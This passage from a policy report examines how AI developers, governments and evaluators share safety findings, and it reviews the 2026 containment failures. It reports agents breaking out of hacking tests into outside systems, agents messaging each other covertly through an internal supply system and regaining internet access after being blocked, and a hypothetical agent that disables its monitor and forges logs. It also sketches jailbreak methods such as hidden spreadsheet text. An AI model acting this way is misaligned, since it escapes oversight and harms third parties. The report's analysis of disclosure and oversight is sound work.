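None of these tasks would create a channel for urgent warnings. Reporting rules would produce accounts of incidents only after they happened, and the plans leave open whether competitors would see them. If the authority also judged whether companies met its standards, members might hesitate to confide in it. The FMF keeps sharing separate from mandatory reporting for the same reason. The authority could still help indirectly. Agreed definitions and tests would save time when one company explained a finding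 to another, and certified auditors could pass warnings between companies if their contracts allowed it.

### Who is left out

SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, belongs to none of these arrangements, including the FMF's agreement. Its chief, Elon Musk, did quickly endorse a September essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for restraint in developing the most advanced systems.

| Developer | 2023 commitments | FMF agreement | 2025 cross-tests | Planning the standards authority |
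|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ten other signatories, such as Nvidia, IBM and Cohere | Yes | No | No | No |
| SpaceXAI | No | No | No | No |
| Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum planned to pilot information sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on this and had not named any participants. Smaller companies need such a pilot most, because they have fewer safety staff to find faults themselves and fewer contacts at the large developers who could warn them.

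The standards authority may not bring in many more developers at first. According to 李, its planners did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, although models that reached a certain capability level could fall under its standards later. Some people in the industry fear that the authority would become a barrier to entry, with the largest companies writing rules that their competitors have to meet.

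Chinese developers are unlikely to be invited into these channels, since American companies use one of them to catch Chinese competitors copying their models. But if Meserole's estimate of the gap is right, Chinese models reach the abilities of American ones within about half a year, and their developers may run into the same faults. Some faults also spread through the copied outputs. An American developer that found a dangerous flaw in a common training method would have good reason to warn DeepSeek, especially because anyone can download DeepSeek's models, and those copies can't be recalled if the flaw is corrected later. The developers have no channel for that warning, so a public announcement may be the only practical way to deliver it.

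### Safety research behind closed doors

Private channels also exclude independent researchers, who can't check the findings or judge whether the channels work. Companies can sign an agreement to join an industry body whether they take it seriously or only want to look responsible. According to 李's account, one person who had worked with the FMF told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create such bodies in response to public worry, and doubted that new ones necessarily solve anything. Stan reports a broader criticism from Bill Gates, who said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

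The Frontier Model Forum defends its narrow approach by arguing that a small group with a defined purpose can connect the right technical teams, avoid burying them in irrelevant messages, and preserve the trust that sharing depends on. It publishes some of its work on safety practices and plans to give a wider group tools that are too sensitive for general release.

This is a good argument for keeping working jailbreaks private, but it is less convincing for general research results. Because Nief and colleagues published their June result on subliminal learning, other researchers could test and correct it within five months. If six companies had circulated it only among themselves, fewer people could have done so.

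The defence also doesn't explain why the FMF keeps the terms of the agreement and basic statistics about its use private. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report what they have done to meet their public commitments, for example six months after making them. The FMF could publish a similar report each year, giving the number of warnings in each category, the typical delay and the number that led a recipient to change something. An outside auditor could verify those figures under a confidentiality agreement, so members would not have to reveal the warnings themselves.

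## What do developers and governments already tell each other?

Developers tell governments about their models voluntarily, mostly through testing agreements. The EU and some American states also require them to report serious incidents. Governments send useful findings back through some of the voluntary channels, but they send back very little of what they learn from mandatory reports. None of these channels is meant to carry the Friday finding from one developer to its rival.

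Government channels include SpaceXAI, which many sources still call xAI, although the industry's own arrangements do not. The company lets CAISI test its models and has signed a White House accord on safety.

### Testing agreements

CAISI's predecessor signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026 the government signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that officials described these partnerships as renegotiated agreements from Joe Biden's presidency. The arrangement has therefore survived a change of government, even though the new administration at first had little interest in regulating AI.

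Developers and governments already share information with each other. CAISI and UK AISI worked together in 2025 to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems and found security problems, and both companies then published the improvements they had made, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). In its own post about the work, OpenAI described flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that operates a computer, and reported that it fixed them within one business day of hearing about them. That is fast, although a security flaw in a product is much easier to fix than a bad training method.

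The findings went back to the company whose product had the flaw. CAISI now has agreements with at least five competing companies, so it may be the first to notice a flaw that their models share. In the Friday example, the first developer could describe the deception to CAISI, which could test the rival's model for the same behaviour and warn the rival without revealing who found it first. The two companies would not need to find each other's contacts or negotiate a confidentiality agreement. But CAISI signs a separate agreement with each company, and those agreements would have to let it use one developer's confidential information to test another's model.

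Developers might also hesitate to share a worrying result with CAISI because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which can restrict their sales. The department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in 2026 and lifted them around the end of June. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, took part in the talks about restoring access to the models. Fall left in July after three months in the job, and the head of NIST took over temporarily. Such turnover makes it harder to share information if the channel depends on people knowing and trusting each other.

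### Review before release

In an executive order on 2 June 2026, the White House told federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for working with developers of "covered frontier models". The law firm Morgan Lewis summarised the order in *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows how a voluntary review can work. At the administration's request, OpenAI first released the models only to a small group of government-approved partners. CAISI did further safety tests during this preview, which lasted about two weeks. OpenAI then released the models publicly. According to Lau and colleagues, a White House official told reporters that the government had not formally approved the release and that companies needed no permission.

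A pause like this would be a good time for a warning, because the developer can still change its plans. Two weeks would be enough for the prepared companies in the Friday example but not the unprepared ones. However, CAISI would have to know about the rival's finding, and nothing in the public accounts of the review suggests that CAISI asks other developers what they have found.

The White House has kept the framework secret, so it is hard to be more definite. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies in early August to end the confusion over how it would treat frontier models. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that officials showed the companies the final document but did not let them scan or photograph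 it, so even attendees had to work from memory.

The same sources told Axios that the framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before its release. They also didn't know who in government would review models, or exactly which models counted as frontier models. According to one of them, the definition amounted to the government telling companies that they would know a frontier model when they made one. The largest developers can call the government to settle such questions, but a smaller company that missed the meeting may not know that it has anything to tell the government.

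### Clearinghouses for cyber threats

The June order also led to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that advanced AI models discover. The Treasury heads it, with help from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. When the White House announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, officials were worried that attackers would use the same models against banks, hospitals and energy networks, as Rozen reported for Reuters.

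According to ICT Business' *US Launches AI Threat Coordination Group*, Gold Eagle is supposed to send information back to defenders in government and industry as a ranked list of threats with advice on fixing them, and to stop several organisations from scanning the same software. The White House did not disclose which companies belong to the group.

But it covers the damage that AI can do to other people's software, and the Friday finding is about a fault in the AI itself. Gold Eagle would be the right place to report a security hole that a developer's model found in a hospital's database, but not the discovery that a training method produces deceptive models.

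The AI-ISAC might be a better fit. ISACs are centres where firms in one sector exchange security warnings, and they have a long and uneven record in fields such as finance and health care. In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, asked the Department of Homeland Security to create one for AI with CAISI and the White House's cyber director. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. According to Cybersecurity Dive, companies would probably use it to exchange warnings and brief the government, which could then alert other businesses to new threats, including vulnerabilities in AI models.

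Seven months later the centre existed only as a draft memo. In February 2026, according to Nextgov, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the federal cybersecurity agency, said that the memo was still "pre-decisional" and that he knew of no launch date. The government was still weighing several ways to split leadership with industry, and it did not want to duplicate what companies already had. That concern is reasonable, since the FMF's members had been sharing information about vulnerabilities for almost a year by then. Gold Eagle has since taken on part of the same work.

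An AI-ISAC would be most useful to companies outside the FMF. It could also include the hospitals and utilities that run AI models and would suffer from the models' flaws. But the Action Plan asked for the exchange of "AI-security threat information". Read strictly, that phrase may not cover a model that misbehaves without an attacker, and the FMF's agreement might not cover it either.

### The Super Intelligence Force

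On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments whose name reflects President Trump's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, CBS News reported.

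Five days later, the task force's leaders said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". Anthropic had just told them about incidents involving its models, including one in which a test model filed visa applications with the State Department. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) published the full statement and noted that it did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or punish a company that ignored it.

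The statement cites no law. It refers to a memorandum of understanding with the developers, and Trump has called the accord "morally binding". But the government can apply pressure in other ways. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official and a leader of the task force, threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Developers have reason to believe him after what happened to Anthropic's models in June.

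The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that this began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The deadline is therefore 12 February 2027. According to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Michael is to build a system through which developers would warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

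The plan could easily make developers more guarded. The October statement told companies to report incidents immediately and, in the same sentence, to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement. FMF members already exchange jailbreaks in private. Demanding that they also report those jailbreaks to the government, which could lead to a police inquiry, would mix sharing with reporting, which the FMF warned against.

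Michael could avoid much of this by creating separate channels for early warnings and for incidents that have harmed someone. He could also have the system send information back to developers. A developer that reports a new jailbreak would benefit from hearing that two others had seen it that week, which only the government would know. The published accounts describe information going only to the government.

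### What the law requires

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found at the end of November that no US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its AI has broken out of a test and entered someone else's systems. The existing duties come from the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The AI Act sets a general duty, and the EU's Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, adds deadlines. The table uses the Code as published in July 2025 and SB 53 as enacted that September.

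| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Essentially the same as California's |
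| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 for a cybersecurity breach | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
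| Confidentiality and onward sharing | Officials must protect trade secrets; no duty to warn other developers | Exempt from public-records requests; the state may inform other officials and the federal government, and publishes an anonymous yearly summary from 2027 | No reports to share until the duty begins |

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 with a 72-hour deadline.

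Few events have triggered these deadlines. According to Fischer and Presta, none of the AI break-ins so far has clearly met the three states' shared definition. The EU's definition has a similar gap. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure, so the Act arguably did not require OpenAI to report it, although OpenAI did. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

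The EU can at least ask for more. According to *Global Rules After the Midterms* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about their recent incidents and also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The second request concerns a property of the models that has not yet harmed anyone, so it is closer to the Friday finding than anything in the reporting rules is. The Commission still depends on the companies to answer honestly, and several civil-society groups have urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check such claims, including those about test results.

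Developers get almost none of this information back. A company that reports an incident to California in January 2027 may help its rivals a year later, when the state publishes a summary without names. By then the rivals will probably have replaced the models they were using. The state can pass a report to the federal government sooner, and CAISI could in principle turn it into a warning, but SB 53 requires neither step.

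Congress has considered adding federal rules. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would set up testing before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents. A bipartisan group in the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would give the federal government oversight of frontier AI. Lau and colleagues report that the House also passed a defence bill, by 216 votes to 212, that would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon, with protection for whistleblowers. Any of these bills not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats have won both chambers of the next Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, so new versions seem likely.

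### A model that turns off its monitor

Suppose an AI agent is working on a developer's internal code. It turns off the software that records its actions, finishes its task, and turns the software back on. Nobody outside the company suffers harm. Staff discover this on 1 March 2027, when all the laws in the table are in force.

In California, whether the company has to report this depends on why and how the agent did it. If the agent left a note explaining that the recorder was slowing it down, it probably deceived nobody, and the company has nothing to report. If it forged entries to hide the gap, the company has to report the episode only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, since SB 53 excludes those tests, and only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people,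 or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

A lawyer could reasonably argue that one forged log falls far short of that. A safety researcher could reply that such a disaster might begin with a model that forges logs. If the researcher's view prevails, the company must tell the Office of Emergency Services by 16 March. The 24-hour deadline doesn't apply, because nobody is in imminent danger. In New York, if the state's definition works the same way, the company would have until about 4 March.

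The state may learn of the episode even if the lawyer wins. SB 53 also requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. A careful company would mention the forged log in its summary, but could easily give it only one line.

Under the EU's AI Act, the company probably has no incident to report, because nobody was harmed and no infrastructure failed. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches would apply if the model had copied its own weights to an outside server, but it is unclear whether turning off a recorder counts. Developers that signed the Code must also update the risk report they give the AI Office if something seriously undermines their argument that a model is safe. A forged log might do that, in which case the AI Office would learn of it from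 the updated risk report.

The Super Intelligence Force's statement covers the most but has the least legal force. Read literally, "incidents involving their models" includes this incident, and "immediately" means 1 March. However, the statement does not define an incident, and a company that reported every odd thing its agents did would send the officials more messages than they could handle.

None of these rules requires the company to tell another developer, even one that trained its agents in the same way and has the same recorder. The company could choose to do so through the FMF on the first day. The states' definition is based on how much damage an event did or could do, but a rival wants to know whether its own models might behave in the same way, and it can learn a lot about that from a harmless episode.

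### Across borders

The 2025 tests by CAISI and UK AISI are the best public example of two governments working on the same models and giving the developers the results. The two institutes had already worked with both developers and employed people who could understand each other's findings. Other countries have much weaker links to American developers. When one of OpenAI's agents breached a website with Australian health statistics, the company told the government by writing to a general public inbox, as Fischer and Presta recount.

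The two institutes also belong to an international network of government AI institutes, which began in November 2024 with ten members, including Japan, Singapore and the EU. Its members have run joint tests to learn how to measure the same behaviour in the same way. A government will trust a test result from abroad more if it uses the same test itself, which helps with the slowest part of any warning. But the network's joint exercises have only compared methods over several months, and have not practised responding to an urgent warning.

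The EU wants a broader agreement. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and argues that incidents like the Hugging Face attack often cross borders and will probably happen again, according to Uuk. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which the civil-society groups have asked the EU to support. The EU had failed to persuade Trump and hopes the new Congress will be more receptive. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has warned that this will take time.

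The United States and China have few channels for sharing information about AI safety, though such channels matter most for dangers that no single country can contain. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither step created a way for an American institute to tell a Chinese one that a common training method was producing deceptive models. No company can deliver such a warning to DeepSeek privately, so it would have to go through diplomats, who would first need someone to explain it to them.

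## How do independent researchers get a finding to everyone it affects?

Independent researchers can test any public model, so they may be the first to notice that several competitors share a flaw. They can also report it to any developer, including those outside industry forums. But no organisation is responsible for passing reports of AI flaws on to every affected developer, so researchers have to find and persuade each company separately.

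### One flaw in five models

Suppose a researcher discovers that text hidden in a spreadsheet bypasses the safeguards in five developers' models. If the flaw affected only one model, the researcher could work with its developer to fix it before revealing it. One team did this with OpenAI, according to OAIMA's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* (2025), a reprinted news article. In late 2023, the team found that GPT-3.5, when asked to repeat certain words a thousand times, would eventually produce names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training data.

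A researcher whose finding affects five developers has to write five reports and negotiate five publication dates, and many people don't try. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral researcher at MIT, called the reporting of AI flaws "a little bit of the Wild West", according to the MIT Media Lab. Some people post working jailbreaks on social media, others tell only one company about a flaw that may affect many, and some stay silent because they fear a ban or a lawsuit.

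Their fear is reasonable because the testing may break a developer's terms of service. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), warns that these terms may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection. To measure how often the spreadsheet trick works, the researcher would probably send thousands of automated prompts and could lose their accounts with all five companies.

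A bug bounty gives the researcher permission to test, but it may stop them from warning anyone else. In 2025, OpenAI offered a reward for a jailbreak that defeated its safeguards on biology, and participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement covering all their prompts and findings. Someone who found the spreadsheet trick under such an agreement could not tell the other four developers. The researcher should therefore warn all five before accepting money from any of them.

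Researchers must also decide how long to wait before publishing. Security researchers usually give a company 90 days to fix a flaw, as the GPT-3.5 team did. That is long enough for another developer to release a new model with the same flaw. Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates software disclosures, normally allows 45 days. The EU's Code of Practice sets a shorter limit when a signatory gives outside evaluators access. The developer can delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days, about six weeks, except in exceptional cases.

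The five developers also need to agree on when to announce their fixes. If one announces its fix in the first week, attackers can try the same trick on the other four models.

Suppose four developers have fixed the flaw after 30 days, and the fifth has not replied. Publishing would make attacks on the fifth company's customers more likely, but they are already at risk without knowing it. If the researcher waited for an answer, a company could prevent publication by ignoring the researcher's emails. It is better to give all five the same publication date at the start and keep to it, leaving out the working examples if the fifth model is still vulnerable. Meanwhile, the researcher can ask CAISI or UK AISI to contact the fifth company. There is less reason to wait if its model is free to download, because existing copies will keep the flaw even after the company fixes it.

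### A coordinator for AI flaws

In March 2025, Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a system for such cases in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. According to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the paper's three main proposals are a standard report that helps developers reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency, protection from lawsuits and account bans for researchers who act in good faith, and a "Disclosure Coordination Center" to track known flaws and efforts to fix them. The Knight Institute, which has long campaigned for legal protection for researchers who study online platforms, welcomed the paper.

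The centre would spare the researcher most of the work in the spreadsheet example. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) explains how the centre could use labels to distribute reports. Meta might subscribe to every report labelled "Llama 3.3", while a government agency might subscribe to everything that affects cybersecurity. The researcher would submit one report with five labels. But labels that name models reach only the developers whose models the researcher has tested. A sixth developer whose model has the same weakness would not receive the report unless it could also subscribe to labels for a type of attack or a training method.

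By late 2026, the standard report was the most developed of these ideas. Researchers who had worked on the ideas tried out earlier versions with hundreds of testers at the hacking conference DEF CON, then built FLARE-AI, a system for reporting flaws and incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* calls it a working demo. It could form the basis of a coordination centre, but a centre would also need staff to check reports and developers who have agreed to answer them.

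Legal protection has advanced less. Signatories of the EU's Code promise not to retaliate against evaluators they admit who follow certain rules. That promise doesn't protect a stranger who finds a flaw through an ordinary account. The bug-bounty companies HackerOne and Bugcrowd support a broader safe harbor, though both would probably gain business if more developers invited outsiders to look for flaws.

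The best evidence for the proposal comes from ordinary software. *FLARE-AI* (2026), the paper that describes the system, cites research showing that disclosure by outsiders improves security and makes companies release fixes much faster. It also warns that coordination is especially hard when a flaw affects several AI systems at once. Software companies can often fix a flaw by changing a few lines of code, but a developer whose training method has taught a model to deceive may have to train it again. A disclosure deadline that works for software could therefore give that developer too little time for the repair, while still making others affected by the flaw wait too long for a warning.

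### Evaluators inside the developers

An outside researcher can find a jailbreak but would struggle to discover the fault in the Friday example, because the evidence is in the company's training records. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with some access to its internal systems, have a better chance. The terms evaluators work under have become more generous during 2026. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report.

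In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gave up any right to veto METR's reports. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

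| Evaluator | What it examines | What the developer may redact | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Narrow preset categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Anthropic decides what falls into a category |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice; six people for four months | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | To publish what employees said, Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
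| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Confidential information | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | Intellectual property and other non-public information | No publication of results on internal-only models; OpenAI approves staff and extra access |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Confidential information | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

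OpenAI can also ask for publication delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

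These limits matter most when a rival needs to know about a finding. Suppose Transluce finds the deception from the Friday example in an internal-only model. Under the terms described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can report this to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive all its findings unredacted. But Transluce can't publish the result, so the rival won't learn of it from Transluce's report.

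METR has more freedom at Anthropic, but Anthropic can redact details of model architecture, and this could still remove information a rival needs, such as the name of a technique that makes models harder to monitor. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

In an earlier project, from August to October, METR staff studied how quickly Anthropic's research was accelerating. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they estimated the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. As a result, few outsiders could check the estimate, though every rival could read it.

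METR could still disagree with Anthropic openly. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Can an evaluator warn another developer?

METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could easily find a danger at one that also exists at the other. The published terms describe reports to the public, the developer and its board, but they don't describe a right to warn a competitor privately. Without that right, an evaluator would probably break its contract by passing on confidential details.

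METR's rules would make even an informal warning difficult. According to its post on confidentiality (METR, 2026), only the researchers directly involved may know about a developer's unreleased models, and they discuss them by codename. If METR researchers working with Anthropic discovered a flaw in a training method that OpenAI also used, they might not be able to tell their METR colleagues working with OpenAI.

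These rules help protect against attackers as well as protecting commercial secrets. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others tried and failed to reach its internal data through a part of its system that it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator that collected warnings from every developer would be an even more attractive target.

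Commercial relationships can also make evaluators cautious. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR needed to stay on good terms with companies, so it offered them a way to drop out silently, challenged relatively few redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between them. A warning that a fault found at one developer probably exists at another would invite such a comparison.

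An evaluator could avoid some of these problems by turning the finding into a test. If METR learned at Anthropic that a model could fool a certain audit, it could add a better one to the audits it runs everywhere, without revealing where the idea came from. Its contracts would have to allow this use of the finding. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence. A right to pass on urgent warnings would fit well in that proposal.

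### When an employee sends the warning

An employee may know about a danger that the company has decided not to disclose. California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report such dangers, but only those whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk.

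Employees can report the problem to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who covers the same risks and has the power to investigate or correct it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the employee every month. The law doesn't protect messages to a rival developer, an evaluator or a journalist. In the Friday example, an employee who couldn't get approval to warn the rival would be safer telling CAISI, which is probably a federal authority under the law, and hoping that it passed the warning on.

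EU law protects more people and, in some cases, public disclosure. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it applies to contractors and former staff as well as employees. They can report to the company or an authority, and the EU's AI Office runs an anonymous reporting tool. They can go public if an authority fails to act properly, usually within three months, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe the public is in imminent danger. But a training method that produces deceptive models may not break any law, in which case the directive wouldn't cover a report about it. The directive also probably doesn't protect a private email to a competitor, because that is neither a report to an authority nor a public disclosure.

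### Public or confidential?

Public disclosure puts pressure on companies to act and reaches every developer at once, including those in China and those that ignore researchers' emails. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra adds a scientific argument, pointing out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor who approves a model in private is therefore asking everyone else to trust a judgement they can't examine.

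Confidential disclosure keeps usable attacks away from people who would carry them out, and companies will show an evaluator things they would never publish. But it also makes findings easy to bury. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) reports that OpenAI apparently knew for months that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki before the public heard about it. An outsider who had found the same activity and promised to keep quiet until OpenAI was ready might have waited just as long to tell anyone else.

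The GPT-3.5 team avoided most of this conflict by telling the company first and the public later. This works if the researcher controls the publication date. An embedded evaluator usually has less control than an outsider, because it needs the developer's permission to come back.

How long a finding stays confidential should depend on how useful it would be to an attacker. For the spreadsheet jailbreak, several weeks of secrecy would protect users while the five developers worked on a fix. A broken safety test or a training method that teaches models to deceive is much less useful to attackers, so a few days to check the result and warn the developers may be enough. The company that found the fault may still want more time, but mainly to protect its reputation or trade secrets.

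## How fast did word travel in the containment failures of 2026?

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside organisations' systems while developers or contractors were testing them. In the two cases with exact dates, the developer told the victims within three days of discovering the break-in. But the break-ins went undiscovered for between eight days and about seven months. No published account describes one developer privately warning another.

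Most of these break-ins happened during tests of hacking ability. In a typical test, the model has to find information hidden on an imitation network that is supposed to have no internet connection. Testers turn off the safeguards that normally block hacking because they want to know the most the model can do. If the network is actually connected, or the model finds a way out, the model may attack a real company.

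The dates for OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI come from their own reports. Those for Google come from the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who keeps a running list of such cases. "Not disclosed" means the accounts cited here don't mention the notice or its date.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Affected party told | Government told | Other developers told privately | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
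| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | EU authorities, date not disclosed | Not disclosed | 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April or later | 24 July | From 27 July | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 9 September |
| UK AISI's test of Anthropic and OpenAI models | 25–28 July | 28 July | By 4 August | UK AISI is itself a government body | The models' developers, by 4 August | 4 August |
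| OpenAI models tested by a contractor | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 4 August |
| Meta | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 5 August |
| Google | May | By July | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 18 September |

The next table gives the intervals in days from the first day of each event. It gives a range where only the month is public.

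| Case | Event to discovery | Discovery to telling those affected | Discovery to telling the public | Event to telling the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 8 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Anthropic's first three (earliest event) | 85–114 | 3 | 6 | 91–120 |
| Anthropic's fourth | 182–242 | 39 at most | 9–39 | 221–251 |
| UK AISI | 3 | 7 at most | 7 | 10 |
| Google | 31–91 | Not disclosed | 49–79 | 110–140 |

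If each developer had called its rivals on the day it discovered a containment failure, the rivals would have heard two days sooner from OpenAI, six days sooner about Anthropic's first three cases, and at least seven weeks sooner from Google. In Anthropic's cases, quicker discovery would have let them hear months sooner.

### The signs OpenAI missed

OpenAI could have acted much earlier. In May, its agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) began leaving each other messages in an internal system meant only for supplying software. By 26 May, some had used the same system to reach the internet. One internal team noticed both behaviours around then, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about this message board.

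Between those dates, a security tool had raised an alarm. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to a hacking test and found the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the system. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents got back onto the internet the next day and into Hugging Face three days after that.

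About eight weeks passed between the late-May observation and the public announcement, and most of the delay was inside one company. The researchers in the Friday example knew the fault they had found was serious, but at OpenAI several people saw parts of the problem and nobody put them together. The company is now writing rules for which behaviours staff must escalate and who may stop a test.

OpenAI did share one warning quickly. On 6 July, a day after opening its security incident, it told JFrog, which makes the software behind the internal system, about a flaw the agents had used. Security teams routinely report software flaws to vendors, so OpenAI's team probably knew whom to contact and what to write. It seems to have had no such routine for telling others that its agents had started working together without permission. OpenAI researchers publicly described the message board on 5 August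 (Fortune, 2026), 39 days after the responders had found it.

Hugging Face, meanwhile, didn't know who had attacked it. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and published an account on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, the companies compared evidence. OpenAI had found stolen credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. If Hugging Face already had that name on 17 July, the companies could have identified the attacker three days sooner through a channel for exchanging such evidence.

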